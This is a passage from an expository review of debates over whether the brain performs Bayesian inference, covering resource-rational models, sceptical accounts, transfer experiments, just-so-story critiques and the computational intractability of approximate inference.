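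They illustrate the difference with a multiple-choice exam in which four answers are equally probable. One code always rules out two wrong answers but can't distinguish the other two. Another identifies the right answer with a probability of 0.8 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the others. The first code transmits more information, 1 bit against 0.96, but a student using it would score 50 per cent on average, compared with 80 per cent using the second.

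Park and Pillow also reanalysed a classic study of how cells in the blowfly's visual system respond to contrast. For forty years, researchers had taken the cells' responses as evidence of information maximisation. Park and Pillow found that the responses better match a code that minimises the average square root of the error, so that an error four times as large is only twice as bad. It is not obvious why errors should matter to a fly in that way. The result would be more convincing if the same loss function predicted the responses of other cells.

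Młynarski and Hermundstad (2018), in *Adaptive coding for dynamic sensory inference*, study sensory coding when the useful information changes from moment to moment. An animal looking for a predator may need enough detail to tell fur from grass. Once it has found the predator, it needs the predator's position and speed, and encoding details of the fur wastes energy. In their simulations, the best code became more precise when the observer was uncertain or surprised, and less precise when the observer knew what to expect. A code designed to reproduce the whole stimulus used more energy and led to different errors. The cost of inference therefore affects what the senses record as well as how the brain later uses it.

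### Can a cost explain any error?

One objection to resource-rational models is that every error is optimal under some computational cost, so a theorist who can choose the cost can never be proved wrong. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs raised this problem in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths. They noted that these models limit time in one task, memory in another and the effort of communication in a third, and warned of "just-so" theorising. They preferred to limit the same thing in every task: how much information the mind can store or transmit. Lieder and Griffiths replied that a shortage of time differs from a shortage of memory, and that a limit on information leaves out how much computing people do with it.

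Critics of bounded accounts point to the size-weight illusion. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier, although larger objects usually weigh more. In one experiment described by Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues, people lifted a 250 g box on its own and then together with two 30 g boxes, and reported that the one box felt heavier than all three. Mandelbaum and colleagues doubt that any limit on resources could make this judgment rational.

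Lieder and Griffiths responded with a Bayesian model in which people estimate an object's density and volume separately and multiply them. *The size-weight illusion and beyond* instead applies Wei and Stocker's formula and treats the illusion as repulsion from an expectation that the two objects are equally dense. Either explanation might be right, but if two such different models can both make the illusion rational, doing so is weak evidence for either model.

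Defenders can answer that requiring optimality still rules out a good deal. *Between repulsion and attraction in serial biases* argues that it makes models less flexible than purely descriptive ones, which may fit data without explaining them. Optimality does limit flexibility once the cost is fixed, but Lieder and Griffiths accept that revising the assumed limits, as their fifth step allows, could produce models that excuse truly irrational errors. They want researchers to measure limits such as processing speed and memory span independently. Where that is impossible, they think a model should have to predict results it was not designed to explain. They admit that the limits are hard to measure, and that this makes the models hard to refute in practice.

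Lieder and Griffiths also describe resource rationality as a method for discovering mental processes, rather than a claim that people are rational. Isolated examples of foolish behaviour therefore don't refute the method. But, as they acknowledge, a successful model doesn't show that people balance costs and benefits well.

The most direct test is to change the cost and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026) did this by varying the time limit. Thirty-nine people read texts with a limit of 30, 60 or 90 seconds while their eye movements were tracked, and were tested on comprehension. With 90 seconds, people read 166 words a minute and skipped 31 per cent of the words. With 30 seconds, they read 192 words a minute, skipped 39 per cent and looked back less often. A resource-rational reader should change in these ways,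 but almost any account of hurried reading would predict the same changes. The evidence would be stronger if a model fitted to one time limit correctly predicted the amount of skipping under the other two.

Another way to test whether people balance accuracy against effort is to give them a second task at the same time. *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (2026) describes an experiment on mental load in a pedestrian-crossing task. In the model that best explained people's choices and response times, load made them less responsive to what they saw. This result is more informative than a general drop in performance because it identifies which part of the decision suffered. But distraction could have this effect even if people did not try to balance accuracy against effort.

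An experimenter could test this more sharply with the coin task by estimating λ from people's judgements of one coin, then having them remember a list of digits while they watch another. If precision takes effort, the digits should make people forget old flips faster and move their estimates closer to a half. If people discount old flips only because they think coins change, the digits should make little difference. A fixed limit on memory could also explain faster forgetting, so the experimenter should vary how much people are paid for accuracy. People trading accuracy against effort should remember more flips when paid more, but people already at a fixed limit could not.

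## The sceptical case: acting like a Bayesian without computing probabilities

Sampling, variational and bounded theorists all think the brain approximates a posterior, but they disagree about how. Sceptics think people could do equally well in most experiments with something simpler, such as a best guess and a rough sense of how far to trust it. They mostly accept the behavioural findings but don't think these show that the brain holds priors and likelihoods and multiplies them together.

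Rahnev makes the sceptical case in *The Bayesian brain*, the 2019 commentary that separated the "as if" view from the realist one. Rahnev argues that researchers find suboptimal behaviour at least as often as optimal behaviour, and that algorithms that don't use Bayes' rule can also produce optimal behaviour. Both points count against the usual argument for the realist view, which is that brains must compute with probabilities because people behave almost optimally.

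Rahnev also sees two practical obstacles for a literally Bayesian brain, besides the computation that marginalisation requires. First, Bayes' rule needs a definite piece of data, such as one green marble, but brain activity is a continuous stream of impulses, and it is unclear how the brain would isolate the response to any one stimulus. Second, the player in the urn game knows that there are two urns and what each contains, whereas a brain has to learn what sorts of things exist and how they affect the senses. A thorough Bayesian would therefore also need a probability distribution over generative models.

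These objections are stronger against exact inference than against approximation. Defenders of approximation can reply that the brain uses one generative model that is good enough and treats a short stretch of activity as the data. But realists would still have no direct evidence for their view.

### How much uncertainty does a decision need?

Researchers often write as if the brain must make decisions from either a single best guess or a complete probability distribution. Rahnev (2017), in *The case against full probability distributions in perceptual decision making*, describes three possibilities in between. Suppose a person is judging the direction in which a bar is moving:

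| What the decision stage receives | Example |
|---|---|
| A best guess | 70° |
| A best guess and indirect clues to its accuracy | 70°, after a quick decision with full attention |
| A best guess and the strength of the evidence for it | 70°, with strong activity in the neurons that prefer 70° |
| A best guess and its spread | 70° ± 30° |
| The full distribution | A probability for every direction |

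Rahnev argues that existing evidence rules out only the first. People can rely more on prior knowledge when the bar is hard to see, and they can tell when to feel confident. Someone with only a best guess could do neither, but any of the other four would make both possible. For example, a person could learn to distrust guesses that took a long time or came with weak neural activity.

Rahnev thinks people's mistakes fit the intermediate possibilities better than the full distribution. People often give one cue more weight than its reliability justifies, and they underuse priors that an experimenter has told them. They can also be more confident in one condition than in another when they are equally accurate in both. Practice brings perceptual judgements closer to optimal, which makes sense if people have to learn what a slow decision or a weak signal implies in each new task, but is harder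 to explain if they already have the full distribution.

A realist can reply that someone who misjudges how noisy a display is will weight it wrongly even if they apply Bayes' rule perfectly, and that practice could correct the misjudgement. Rahnev responds that if people so often fail to use full distributions properly, it is hard to see why the brain would represent them at all.

### A rule that imitates reliability weighting

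The block problem shows how much a person could do using only the strength of the evidence. The block looked 50 mm wide and felt 55 mm wide. Touch had twice the standard deviation of sight, and the ideal estimate was 51 ± 0.89 mm.

Suppose each sense passes on only its best estimate and the height of its peak of neural activity. If both patterns of activity are Gaussian and have the same total, the one that is half as wide is twice as high. Someone who weights each estimate by the height of its peak therefore gives sight two thirds of the weight and touch one third. Their combined estimate is 51.7 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.94 mm. This is less precise than the ideal observer's estimate but more precise than sight alone, and an experimenter would need a lot of data to tell this strategy from the ideal one. If the person learns through practice to use the square of the height instead,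 the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, exactly those of the ideal observer, still without the person calculating a variance or a probability.

The rule fails when the evidence has more than one peak. Suppose the commuter thinks their bicycle is most probably at the north end of the rack but could well be at the south end, and then learns that the north end was closed all day. With a full distribution, they would go straight to the south end, but with only a best guess and its strength, they would not know where to look next.

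Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, tested this kind of case. They showed 32 people a grid of 49 coloured circles for half a second. One colour appeared 16 times and three others appeared 11 times each. In one condition people picked the most common of the four colours, and were right 69.2 per cent of the time. In the other they chose between the most common colour and one other, but learned which two only after the grid had disappeared. Someone who had kept only their strongest impression, say blue, would have to guess if the choice was between white and green.

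Yeon and Rahnev used the four-colour answers to predict accuracy in the two-colour condition. People should have scored 84.2 per cent if they kept all four impressions and 79.7 per cent if they kept only the strongest. They scored 78 per cent. In a second experiment, ten people each completed 3,000 trials with six symbols instead of four colours. The corresponding predictions were 77.5 and 70.1 per cent, and people scored 71.6 per cent. Models in which people kept the two or three strongest impressions also fitted worse than the model with only one.

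This is good evidence that people lose most of the available information before they make a deliberate choice, but it doesn't show where they lose it. Rahnev accepts that sensory areas might contain a full distribution that never reaches the decision stage. The result is also less of a problem for sampling theories in which people take very few draws, because Rahnev counts a single sample as a point estimate.

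Confidence provides another test, because a Bayesian's confidence in a choice should equal the probability that the choice is correct. If the probabilities of three options are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on one trial, and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on another, a Bayesian who picks the first option should be equally confident both times. Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, found that people's confidence depended on how the evidence for the best option compared with the evidence for the runner-up, so people should feel surer on the second trial. A Bayesian's confidence should also depend on prior knowledge as well as sensory noise, but *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information* suggests that people's confidence in what they perceive does not take prior knowledge into account.

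These findings count against one version of the realist view, but they don't all support the same alternative. Comparing the best option with the second-best requires some information about the second-best, which Yeon and Rahnev's participants seem to have lost.

### Learning the answers without the reasons

People could also learn Bayesian answers from experience. Suppose someone who has never looked inside the urns watches a thousand draws and is told after each one which urn the marble came from. About 560 of the marbles will be green, and about 320 of those will have come from urn A. By counting, the person learns that a green marble comes from urn A 57 per cent of the time. This is the correct posterior, and the person has found it without knowing the prior or the likelihood.

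Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma argued in 2017 that neural networks trained on ordinary tasks can also give nearly the same answers as probabilistic inference, without any built-in machinery for probabilities. This can happen because the average of the posterior is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error, so a flexible network trained to reduce that error will approach it if given enough examples.

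Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* that if optimal behaviour were enough to make a system probabilistic, any sufficiently flexible network would qualify. They add that a network might learn a representation of probability that nobody designed. Near-optimal answers are therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that a system represents probabilities.

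Simple rules raise the same problem. Lippl and colleagues imagine a pedestrian judging the speed of a car, who uses the rule

estimate = (a × usual speed + measured speed) / (1 + a)

where a is larger when the pedestrian is less certain. Suppose cars on this road usually travel at 50 km/h, and this one seems to be doing 60. If a is 0.25 on a clear day, the estimate is 58 km/h. If a is 4 in fog, the estimate is 52 km/h. A pedestrian could arrive at this rule just by noticing that their guesses are often wrong in fog. But the rule also gives exactly the Bayesian estimate for a Gaussian prior with a variance of 1 and a Gaussian measurement error with a variance of a.

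No experiment on this one task could show whether the pedestrian is following a rule of thumb or applying Bayes' rule. This is a problem for sceptics as well as realists, because their claims are equally hard to test here.

### Recombining what people have learned

*Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* (Maloney and Mamassian, 2009) proposed testing whether people can transfer what they have learned to a new combination without further practice, as a way to tell whether they compute probabilities or only act as if they do.

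Suppose the experimenter in the urn game announces that urn A will now be picked only 20 per cent of the time. Someone who knows what the urns contain can multiply the new prior by the old likelihood, which gives 0.16 for A and 0.32 for B, and should immediately start answering "B" when they see a green marble. A player who has only learned by counting that green usually means A will keep answering "A" until feedback corrects them.

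*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) describes an early positive result by Sato and Körding. People learned to locate a target under one prior, with both a reliable and an unreliable cue. The prior then changed, and for 200 trials people saw only one cue. When the other cue returned, without feedback, people immediately gave it a different weight from before. They had never practised that cue with the new prior, so a table of learned responses could not explain the change.

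Kiryakova and colleagues set a harder task, in which twenty-six people had to find a hidden octopus on a screen using a cloud of eight dots as a clue. One octopus stayed close to its usual place and another roamed more widely, so people had two priors to learn. After 900 trials with tightly clustered or moderately scattered dots, the experimenters added widely scattered ones. Given the variances used, an ideal observer's weight on the dots should drop from 0.47 for moderate scatter to 0.18 for wide scatter with the octopus that stays close, and from 0.85 to 0.58 with the one that roams.

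In Kiryakova and colleagues' first experiment, people gave the very scattered dots slightly less weight than the moderately scattered ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.103). In a second experiment, the researchers told 12 new people that one octopus tended to stay in a particular area while the other moved quite a bit. This time the difference was significant (p = 0.034), though people still trusted the scattered dots far too much. Both groups had learned the priors well. When there were no dots, the spread of their guesses almost matched the spread of the octopus's true positions.

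The results don't fit a learned table of responses very well either, because the weight on the new dots did not fall with practice. The contrast between the two experiments is also weaker than it looks, because their p-values fall on either side of an arbitrary threshold.

People might transfer perfectly but misjudge how reliable the dots are. To deal with this problem, Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, estimated each person's own prior and likelihood from the learning trials. They then predicted how much that person should change the weight on the dots in the new condition, and divided the actual change by the predicted one to get a transfer score. If the weight should fall from 0.8 to 0.6 but falls only to 0.7, the score is 0.5. A perfect Bayesian would score 1, and someone who did not transfer at all would score 0.

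People in this task used splashes to guess where a coin had landed in a pond. In the first experiment, they had seen each prior and each amount of scatter before, but not in the new combination. Their average transfer scores were 0.59 if they had learned the two priors one after the other and 0.46 if they had learned them together, but the difference was not significant. A replication with 159 people gave medians of 0.52 and 0.50. Overall, people transferred about half as much as they should have.

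The second experiment introduced an amount of scatter that people had never seen. The median score was 0.85 when this amount fell between two familiar ones and 0.35 when it was greater than either (0.84 and 0.40 in the replication). These scores are less reliable than those from the first experiment, because people based their guesses almost entirely on the splashes. This made each person's prior hard to estimate, and individual scores varied widely.

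A Bayesian observer with the correct generative model should do equally well inside and outside the familiar range. A Bayesian model still fitted the data better than three alternatives, in which people ignored the prior, learned a straight-line rule or relied on remembered examples. Lin and colleagues suggest that people learn a mapping from the evidence to an approximate posterior, which works well only near the cases they have practised. This is amortised inference, so the results may be a bigger problem for a literal realist than for a defender of approximation.

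Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, reversed the logic of the transfer test by changing the prior and the cost of errors together so that the best response stayed the same. Someone who has only learned which response to make can carry on as before, whereas someone who combines a prior with a cost has to learn both again and should temporarily do worse. Sohn and Jazayeri found evidence for the Bayesian strategy when people timed intervals, but not when they adapted to a display that rotated the direction of their movements. People may therefore use different methods in different tasks.

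### Uncertainty, or just fog?

Lippl and colleagues think that even perfect transfer can be ambiguous. In Sato and Körding's task, the prior and likelihood were Gaussian and the aim was to minimise squared error, so the best answer was the most probable location. A person could find it by adding a penalty for distance from the cue to a penalty for distance from the target's usual place, and choosing the location with the smallest total. Someone who had learned each penalty separately could combine them in a new way without using probabilities. The same objection applies to the octopus and coin tasks, because they also used Gaussian distributions.

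Lippl and colleagues therefore want to test calculations that make little sense without probabilities. They call this *probabilistic transfer*. Suppose that in clear weather a person learns how braking distance depends on speed. A car needs 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 80 metres from 120 km/h, because the distance grows with the square of the speed. In fog, a car seems to be doing 60 km/h, but the person's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 30 km/h. The average braking distance is then

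20 × (60² + 30²) / 60² = 25 metres.

Someone who puts their best guess of the speed into the rule will say 20 metres. If people who had never practised in fog said 25, that answer would be hard to explain without probabilities, because a rule of thumb gives no reason to add 5 metres instead of 2 or 10. The experimenter would first have to estimate each person's uncertainty from a different task, so that nobody could adjust the estimate afterwards to fit the answer.

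A 2008 experiment by Louise Whiteley and Maneesh Sahani comes close to this. They asked participants which of two visual stimuli was shifted further to one side, with different rewards for the two answers. To earn the most, participants had to weigh each reward by the probability of being right. Lippl and colleagues report that participants did so almost optimally without immediate feedback, which makes learning by trial and error an unlikely explanation.

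It can also be unclear what the brain represents. A pedestrian who waits longer before crossing in fog might be responding to uncertainty about the car's speed, or might just have learned to be careful in fog. Lippl and colleagues propose looking for *source invariance*, meaning that the brain responds in the same way to the same amount of uncertainty, whatever causes it. If light fog at night and thick fog by day make speed equally hard to judge, neurons that represent uncertainty about speed should respond equally in both cases, and an experimenter should not be able to tell from their activity which case it was. The response should also be specific to speed, so it should not change when only the car's colour is hard to see.

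Holding the stimulus constant doesn't settle this. In 2020 Edgar Walker and colleagues found that activity in monkeys' primary visual cortex carried information about the animals' uncertainty even when the contrast of the image stayed the same. But Lippl and colleagues note that the neurons might have represented the monkey's own estimate of the contrast, which could still have varied from trial to trial. Olivier Hénaff and colleagues found better evidence the same year. The variability of individual neurons in the same brain area reflected several sources of uncertainty. But they did not measure behaviour, so they could not show whether the monkeys used this information.

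### What would settle the question

Rahnev would count it as decisive evidence if people used information that only a full distribution preserves. An experimenter could test for this by presenting stimuli compatible with two or three quite different interpretations, or by offering more than two options. Yeon and Rahnev's experiments did this, and a realist would have to show that people keep the weaker possibilities in mind under other conditions.

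Xue and Rahnev (2026), in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, add a second standard. They would accept that people use Bayes' rule in a task if models that apply the rule explicitly fit the data better than models that do not. To make the comparison fair, they suggest a simple task in which people judge tilt under four priors, four sets of rewards and four levels of contrast. A rule that compares the strength of a signal with a threshold might produce the same responses as Bayes' rule in a few of these 64 conditions, but would be less likely to do so in all of them. They report that in studies of confidence so far, models based on the strength of the evidence have done better than explicitly Bayesian ones.

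By this standard, some sampling, amortised and predictive coding models are not explicitly Bayesian, even though their designers meant them to approximate Bayesian inference. Xue and Rahnev also accept that repeated failures would not refute Bayesian models of what the mind is trying to achieve. Much of their argument is therefore against literal realists. A sampling theorist such as Sanborn, who thinks the brain can be Bayesian without representing probabilities, could agree with much of it.

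A realist can explain away most single failures by saying that the person had the wrong prior. That explanation is weaker if the experimenter has already estimated the person's prior and likelihood, as Lin and colleagues did. Lippl and colleagues would conclude that a person was using heuristics if no single distribution could explain that person's behaviour across several tasks, or if the distribution had to become more complicated with each new task.

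The two sides would still disagree if people could carry the average and spread of a Gaussian belief into one new task after another, but lost track of the second possibility whenever there were two. Rahnev would say that they have a best guess and its spread, but not a full distribution. Lippl and colleagues would count this as probabilistic, because nothing in probability theory favours complicated distributions over simple ones.

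## Whether the approximation claim can be tested, and whether approximation helps

Critics also raise three objections to the approximation claim, none of which a single experiment could settle. They argue that the claim is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour, that approximating a posterior can be as hard as calculating it exactly, and that a mind with limited resources may do better by not approximating Bayesian inference at all.

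### Just-so stories

A Bayesian model needs a prior, a likelihood and a loss function, and an approximate one also needs an algorithm. A theorist who can choose all four after seeing the data can fit almost any result. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis compared such models to Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features.

One of Bowers and Davis's examples is the slow-motion prior that Weiss and colleagues assumed to explain why faint patterns seem slow. Other researchers then found that faint patterns moving fast often seem faster than they are. Stocker and Simoncelli had not seen this in their own data, but wrote that their model could fit it with a prior that rises at high speeds. Bowers and Davis object that the only reason to adopt such a prior would be to fit the result. The objection is fair, although the original model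 could have failed the rhombus tests.

Theorists have similar freedom in choosing a loss function. Goalkeepers save more penalties if they wait to see where the ball is going, but they usually jump early. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie suggested in 2009 that goalkeepers are optimal because they also want to avoid the embarrassment of conceding a goal while standing still. Bowers and Davis find this plausible. But if goalkeepers had waited, a theorist could have called that optimal too, for stopping goals.

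Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, worry more about easily overlooked assumptions. Bayes' rule itself has little psychological content, so most of a model's content comes from its set of hypotheses and its approximation algorithm. Theorists often don't make clear whether the algorithm is a claim about the mind or just a convenient way to compute predictions. They also seldom measure the environment people have supposedly adapted to.

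*How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* adds that people will look more rational than they are if researchers focus on tasks that people do well and choose a different model for each. *Post hoc rationalism in science* (2011) argues that the habit of calling judgements optimal after seeing the data extends well beyond Bayesian models. Mangalam makes the same complaint about neuroscience in *The myth of the Bayesian brain* and prefers theories that explain prediction without probabilities, such as ecological psychology and dynamic systems theory.

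### One response, three explanations

Suppose a person looks at a block in dim light and opens finger and thumb to grasp it. Sight has a standard deviation of 2 mm, and so do the widths of the blocks. The posterior mean is then halfway between the average block and the width the person sees. On one trial the block looks 54 mm wide, and the person opens their grip to 52 mm. At least three observers would do this:

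| Observer | Grasping | Stating the width | Grasping with more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects blocks of about 50 mm and minds both kinds of error equally | 52 mm | 52 mm | 52 mm |
| Expects blocks of about 48.1 mm, but thinks too narrow a grip is three times as bad as too wide a one | 52 mm | 51 mm | 52 mm |
| Has a flat prior, but starts from a guess of 50 mm and stops halfway to the right answer | 52 mm | 52 mm | 53 mm |

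The first two observers apply Bayes' rule exactly, with different priors and losses, and the third approximates it. All three open their grip to 25 mm plus half the width they see for every block, so showing them more blocks would not help an experimenter tell their average responses apart.

New tasks do help tell the observers apart. If people have to state the width, and errors in either direction cost the same, the observer who feared a narrow grip should give a smaller answer than the others. If people have more time to grasp, only the observer who stopped early should change. (The table assumes that the extra time takes this observer three quarters of the way.) A theorist's predictions for these two tasks can be wrong only if the prior, loss and stopping point are fitted to the first task and then kept fixed, rather than fitted again each time. Sohn and Jazayeri's matched priors and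 costs, and the transfer tests, rely on the same logic.

### Models and frameworks

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that the critics confuse models with frameworks. They say evidence can refute a particular model, such as one of how people judge speed, but not the Bayesian approach as a whole, and that the same is true of germ theory and natural selection. Scientists judge a framework by whether it leads to new, correct predictions or only to models that need constant patching.

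They also deny that Bayesian models are unusually flexible. Someone building a neural network model of reading has to choose its architecture, learning rule and training words. Builders of such models often make a word's starting activation proportional to the logarithm of its frequency only because this fits the data, whereas a Bayesian at least has to state the prior openly.

Researchers can also measure a prior independently, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum did with the baking times of real cakes. Some predictions hold for any prior. If people learn and remember in a Bayesian way, information passed from person to person should gradually change until it reflects what they all expected beforehand. Experimenters can test this with any kind of material.

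In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues say that Bayesian researchers already compare models rigorously and study algorithms as well as goals. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of visual search that tested Bayesian models against seven alternatives.

In a second paper, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) say they never claimed that Bayesian models are more flexible than others, only that they are no less flexible. They still think that a model's success is weak evidence for its prior, because a different prior and likelihood would probably fit just as well. But they accept that researchers should judge the framework by comparing models and looking for novel predictions. The two sides therefore share a standard but disagree about how often Bayesian models meet it.

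Bowers and Davis also disagree with Griffiths and colleagues about what counts as approximating Bayesian inference. For Bowers and Davis, a theory makes the stronger claim about the mind only if it says that the mind stores priors as distributions, estimates likelihoods and multiplies the two for at least some of the alternative hypotheses. Griffiths and colleagues doubt that anyone believes the mind works this way. They think a person who judges new cases by their similarity to remembered ones may be approximating Bayesian inference, even though nothing in the process looks like Bayes' rule.

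This makes the claim easier to defend but also weaker. If any process that gives nearly Bayesian answers counts as an approximation, then saying that people approximate adds nothing to the finding that their answers are nearly Bayesian. Bowers and Davis point out that psychologists were already looking for simple processes that work well and didn't need a Bayesian analysis to do so. The claim is more informative if it includes an algorithm that makes specific errors, as the sampling and variational accounts try to do.

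### Why approximating can be as hard as calculating

Defenders usually say that people approximate because exact inference is too hard. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij's 2011 letter *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* pointed out that approximate inference is often too hard as well.

"Hard" has a technical meaning here. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. With 100 unknowns, an efficient algorithm might take 100², or 10,000, steps, while one whose steps double with each added unknown takes about 10³⁰. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient algorithm for every case of it could also be used to solve a vast class of other problems efficiently, including many kinds of timetabling and route planning. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists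 believe that none exists.

A seating plan shows why approximation may not help. Suppose a host has to seat 30 guests at three tables so that no two enemies sit together. This kind of puzzle is NP-hard for long guest lists. Suppose also that enemies at the same table always quarrel. An observer knows who the enemies are and initially thinks all seating plans are equally probable. The observer then hears that the dinner passed without a quarrel, and has to infer which plan the host used.

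Any plan with a posterior probability above zero solves the host's puzzle, so a method that could always find even a very improbable explanation quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly. Sampling doesn't avoid the problem. If only six of about 200 trillion possible plans work, someone who imagined plans at random would need about 34 trillion attempts on average to find one. A Metropolis chain would do no better, because all the wrong plans have zero probability and comparing them doesn't show which way to move.

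Kwisthout and colleagues describe similar results for the *most probable explanation*, the combination of hidden causes with the highest posterior probability. Finding this combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable or one whose probability is above a fixed threshold, however low.

Even a nearly optimal explanation might be far from the truth. Kwisthout (2015) explains that approximation algorithms in computer science typically guarantee an answer whose value is within some bound of the best answer's. But two explanations with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.31 can disagree about every unknown. A psychologist who says that people approximate the best explanation needs to specify whether people's answers are close to it in probability or in content.

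Predictive coding doesn't avoid the problem either, although some of its supporters have said that it makes Bayesian inference tractable. Calculating a prediction error is easy, but making the prediction or updating the hypothesis afterwards is NP-hard if the generative model can have any structure. This is true even if each level of the hierarchy has only one yes-or-no hypothesis and one yes-or-no prediction, because any number of other variables may connect them.

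Researchers often get good answers quickly from approximate algorithms, which seems to conflict with these results. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the algorithms work well only on some of the problems that the model allows. NP-hardness means that no efficient algorithm handles every case, but many cases may still be easy.

### Restrictions that make inference easy

Seating the guests would be easy if they all lived on one street and quarrelled only with their next-door neighbours. The host could go down the street, alternating guests between two of the tables. The difficulty depends on how far the connections between the unknowns spread. Computer scientists measure this with *treewidth*, which is roughly the number of unknowns that someone has to keep track of at once while solving the problem. A chain has a treewidth of 1, and a ten-by-ten grid has a treewidth of 10.

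If each edge in the dark bedroom has eight possible orientations, a chain of 100 edges would take about 6,000 steps. A ten-by-ten grid would take just under a trillion, far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible arrangements of its edges. A hundred-by-hundred grid would take more than 10⁹⁰ steps with the same method.

Sometimes an observer wants the most probable combination of a few unknowns after summing over the rest. Low treewidth alone doesn't make this easy. There must also be few combinations to choose from, or one that is clearly the most probable. With yes-or-no unknowns, the known upper limit on the extra computation is a factor of 2 if the best combination has a probability of 0.5, but nearly 4 million if its probability is 0.1. A clear scene with many hidden causes can therefore be easier to interpret than an ambiguous one with fewer.

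Defenders can reply that the brain only has to solve the problems it meets. Kwisthout and colleagues agree and see great potential in Bayesian models. They want theorists to state which restrictions on those problems they are assuming, prove that these restrictions make the problems tractable, and check that they are realistic.

But some of these restrictions make exact inference easy too. If approximation worked only where exact inference was already easy, the difficulty of exact inference would be no reason to approximate. Kwisthout wrote in 2015 that it was not yet clear whether approximating the best explanation could be tractable under different conditions from computing it exactly. Kwisthout noted in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2016) that researchers understood much better when exact inference is tractable than when approximation is.

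Approximation can still be worthwhile on problems that are tractable in this technical sense. Exact inference on the ten-by-ten grid counts as tractable but takes nearly a trillion steps, while a mean-field observer needs about 12,000 terms to work out how well a belief fits the prior. A brain with a fraction of a second to interpret the scene would have good reason to approximate.

A sampling theorist therefore has to show that a chain can reach the probable hypotheses fast enough on the problems people face, without getting stuck as it does with the seating plan. A variational theorist can usually show that the method is fast, but also has to show that the answer is accurate enough, because a mean-field approximation doesn't guarantee this in general. The brain could improve the approximation by keeping track of some of the connections between unknowns, but choosing which ones to keep may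 also be a hard problem.

### Should a limited mind approximate the ideal?

Bounded-inference theorists often start with a generative model, work out the exact posterior, and then look for the best affordable approximation. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, thinks this search is too narrow. The argument can be put in four steps:

1. A mind with limited resources should use whatever method gives the best balance between accuracy and cost.
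2. Approximating a posterior is only one such method. Icard has shown that a simple rule can sometimes do better with the same resources.
3. The cost of a method depends on how the mind represents the problem, and the mind may be able to choose between representations.
4. Limited resources therefore don't imply that people should approximate the posterior of the theorist's chosen model, by sampling or in any other way.

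Davis adds that a mind that could run a Metropolis chain would already have what it needs for several other methods, including exact calculation. A theorist who assumes that people sample should therefore explain why people don't use one of those methods instead.

In one of Davis's examples, an observer watches someone walk around a shopping mall and predicts their next step. The shopper has several sub-goals, such as buying each item on a list. An exact observer considers every combination of sub-goals, so the number of calculations grows exponentially with the number of sub-goals. An observer who uses *rejection sampling* imagines a random list and a trip to go with it, and starts again if the trip doesn't match the steps they have seen. The more unusual those steps are, the more attempts this takes. If one imagined trip in 20 matches, the observer needs 20 attempts on average.

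Suppose there are four possibilities for each sub-goal, and the observer has seen three steps and wants to predict the fourth. If each calculation or random choice counts as one unit of work, the costs are:

| Number of sub-goals | Exact answer | One sample, ordinary route (1 in 20) | One sample, unusual route (1 in 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 140 | 35,000 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 280 | 70,000 |

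With three sub-goals, the exact answer takes less computation than a single sample. With ten sub-goals and an ordinary route, 100 samples take only 28,000 units of computation, far fewer than the exact answer. But if the route is unusual, 100 samples take 7 million units, more than exact calculation. Neither method is always better, which supports Davis's view that theorists can't just assume sampling. However, rejection sampling is especially wasteful, and a better sampler would do well in more of these cases, so the example is stronger evidence against the general assumption than against MCMC.

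Observers could also ignore sub-goals and memorise how often people take each step after each sequence of earlier ones. A prediction would then take one unit of work, but they would have to remember a very large number of probabilities, which would be useless in any other mall. Someone who instead learns what a shopper likes can use that knowledge elsewhere, and can learn from trips they only partly saw.

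Davis proposes judging a representation by its usefulness, averaged over the tasks a person expects to face, minus the effort of learning and remembering it. Suppose memorising the routes through one mall takes 500 units of effort, and each prediction from them takes 1 more. Learning a shopper's preferences takes 2,000 units, and each prediction from those takes 64. For 100 predictions in one mall, memorising takes 600 units and learning preferences takes 8,400. If the same predictions are spread over 50 malls, memorising takes 25,100 units and learning preferences still takes 8,400. A generative model based on the shopper's preferences is therefore not worth learning for a person who only ever visits one mall, but most people live in a more varied world.

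Defenders' best reply draws on this variety. Griffiths and colleagues argue that the brain has to answer many questions it could not have foreseen, and that using a separate rule for each would lead to contradictions. A person might infer from one rule that Berlin is bigger than Hamburg because it is a capital, and from another that capitals are usually smaller than other cities. Probability theory prevents such contradictions, but a rough approximation may not, because someone who answers each question from a few fresh samples can easily contradict themselves. The argument therefore supports a general model of the world more strongly than it supports any particular approximation.

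Davis's proposal also has a difficulty, because finding the best combination of representation and method may be harder than any of the problems it is supposed to solve, and people rarely know which tasks they will face. Davis acknowledges both points and suggests that people gradually modify representations that have worked before. That is a reasonable hypothesis about learning, but accepting it means giving up the idea that people find the best combination.

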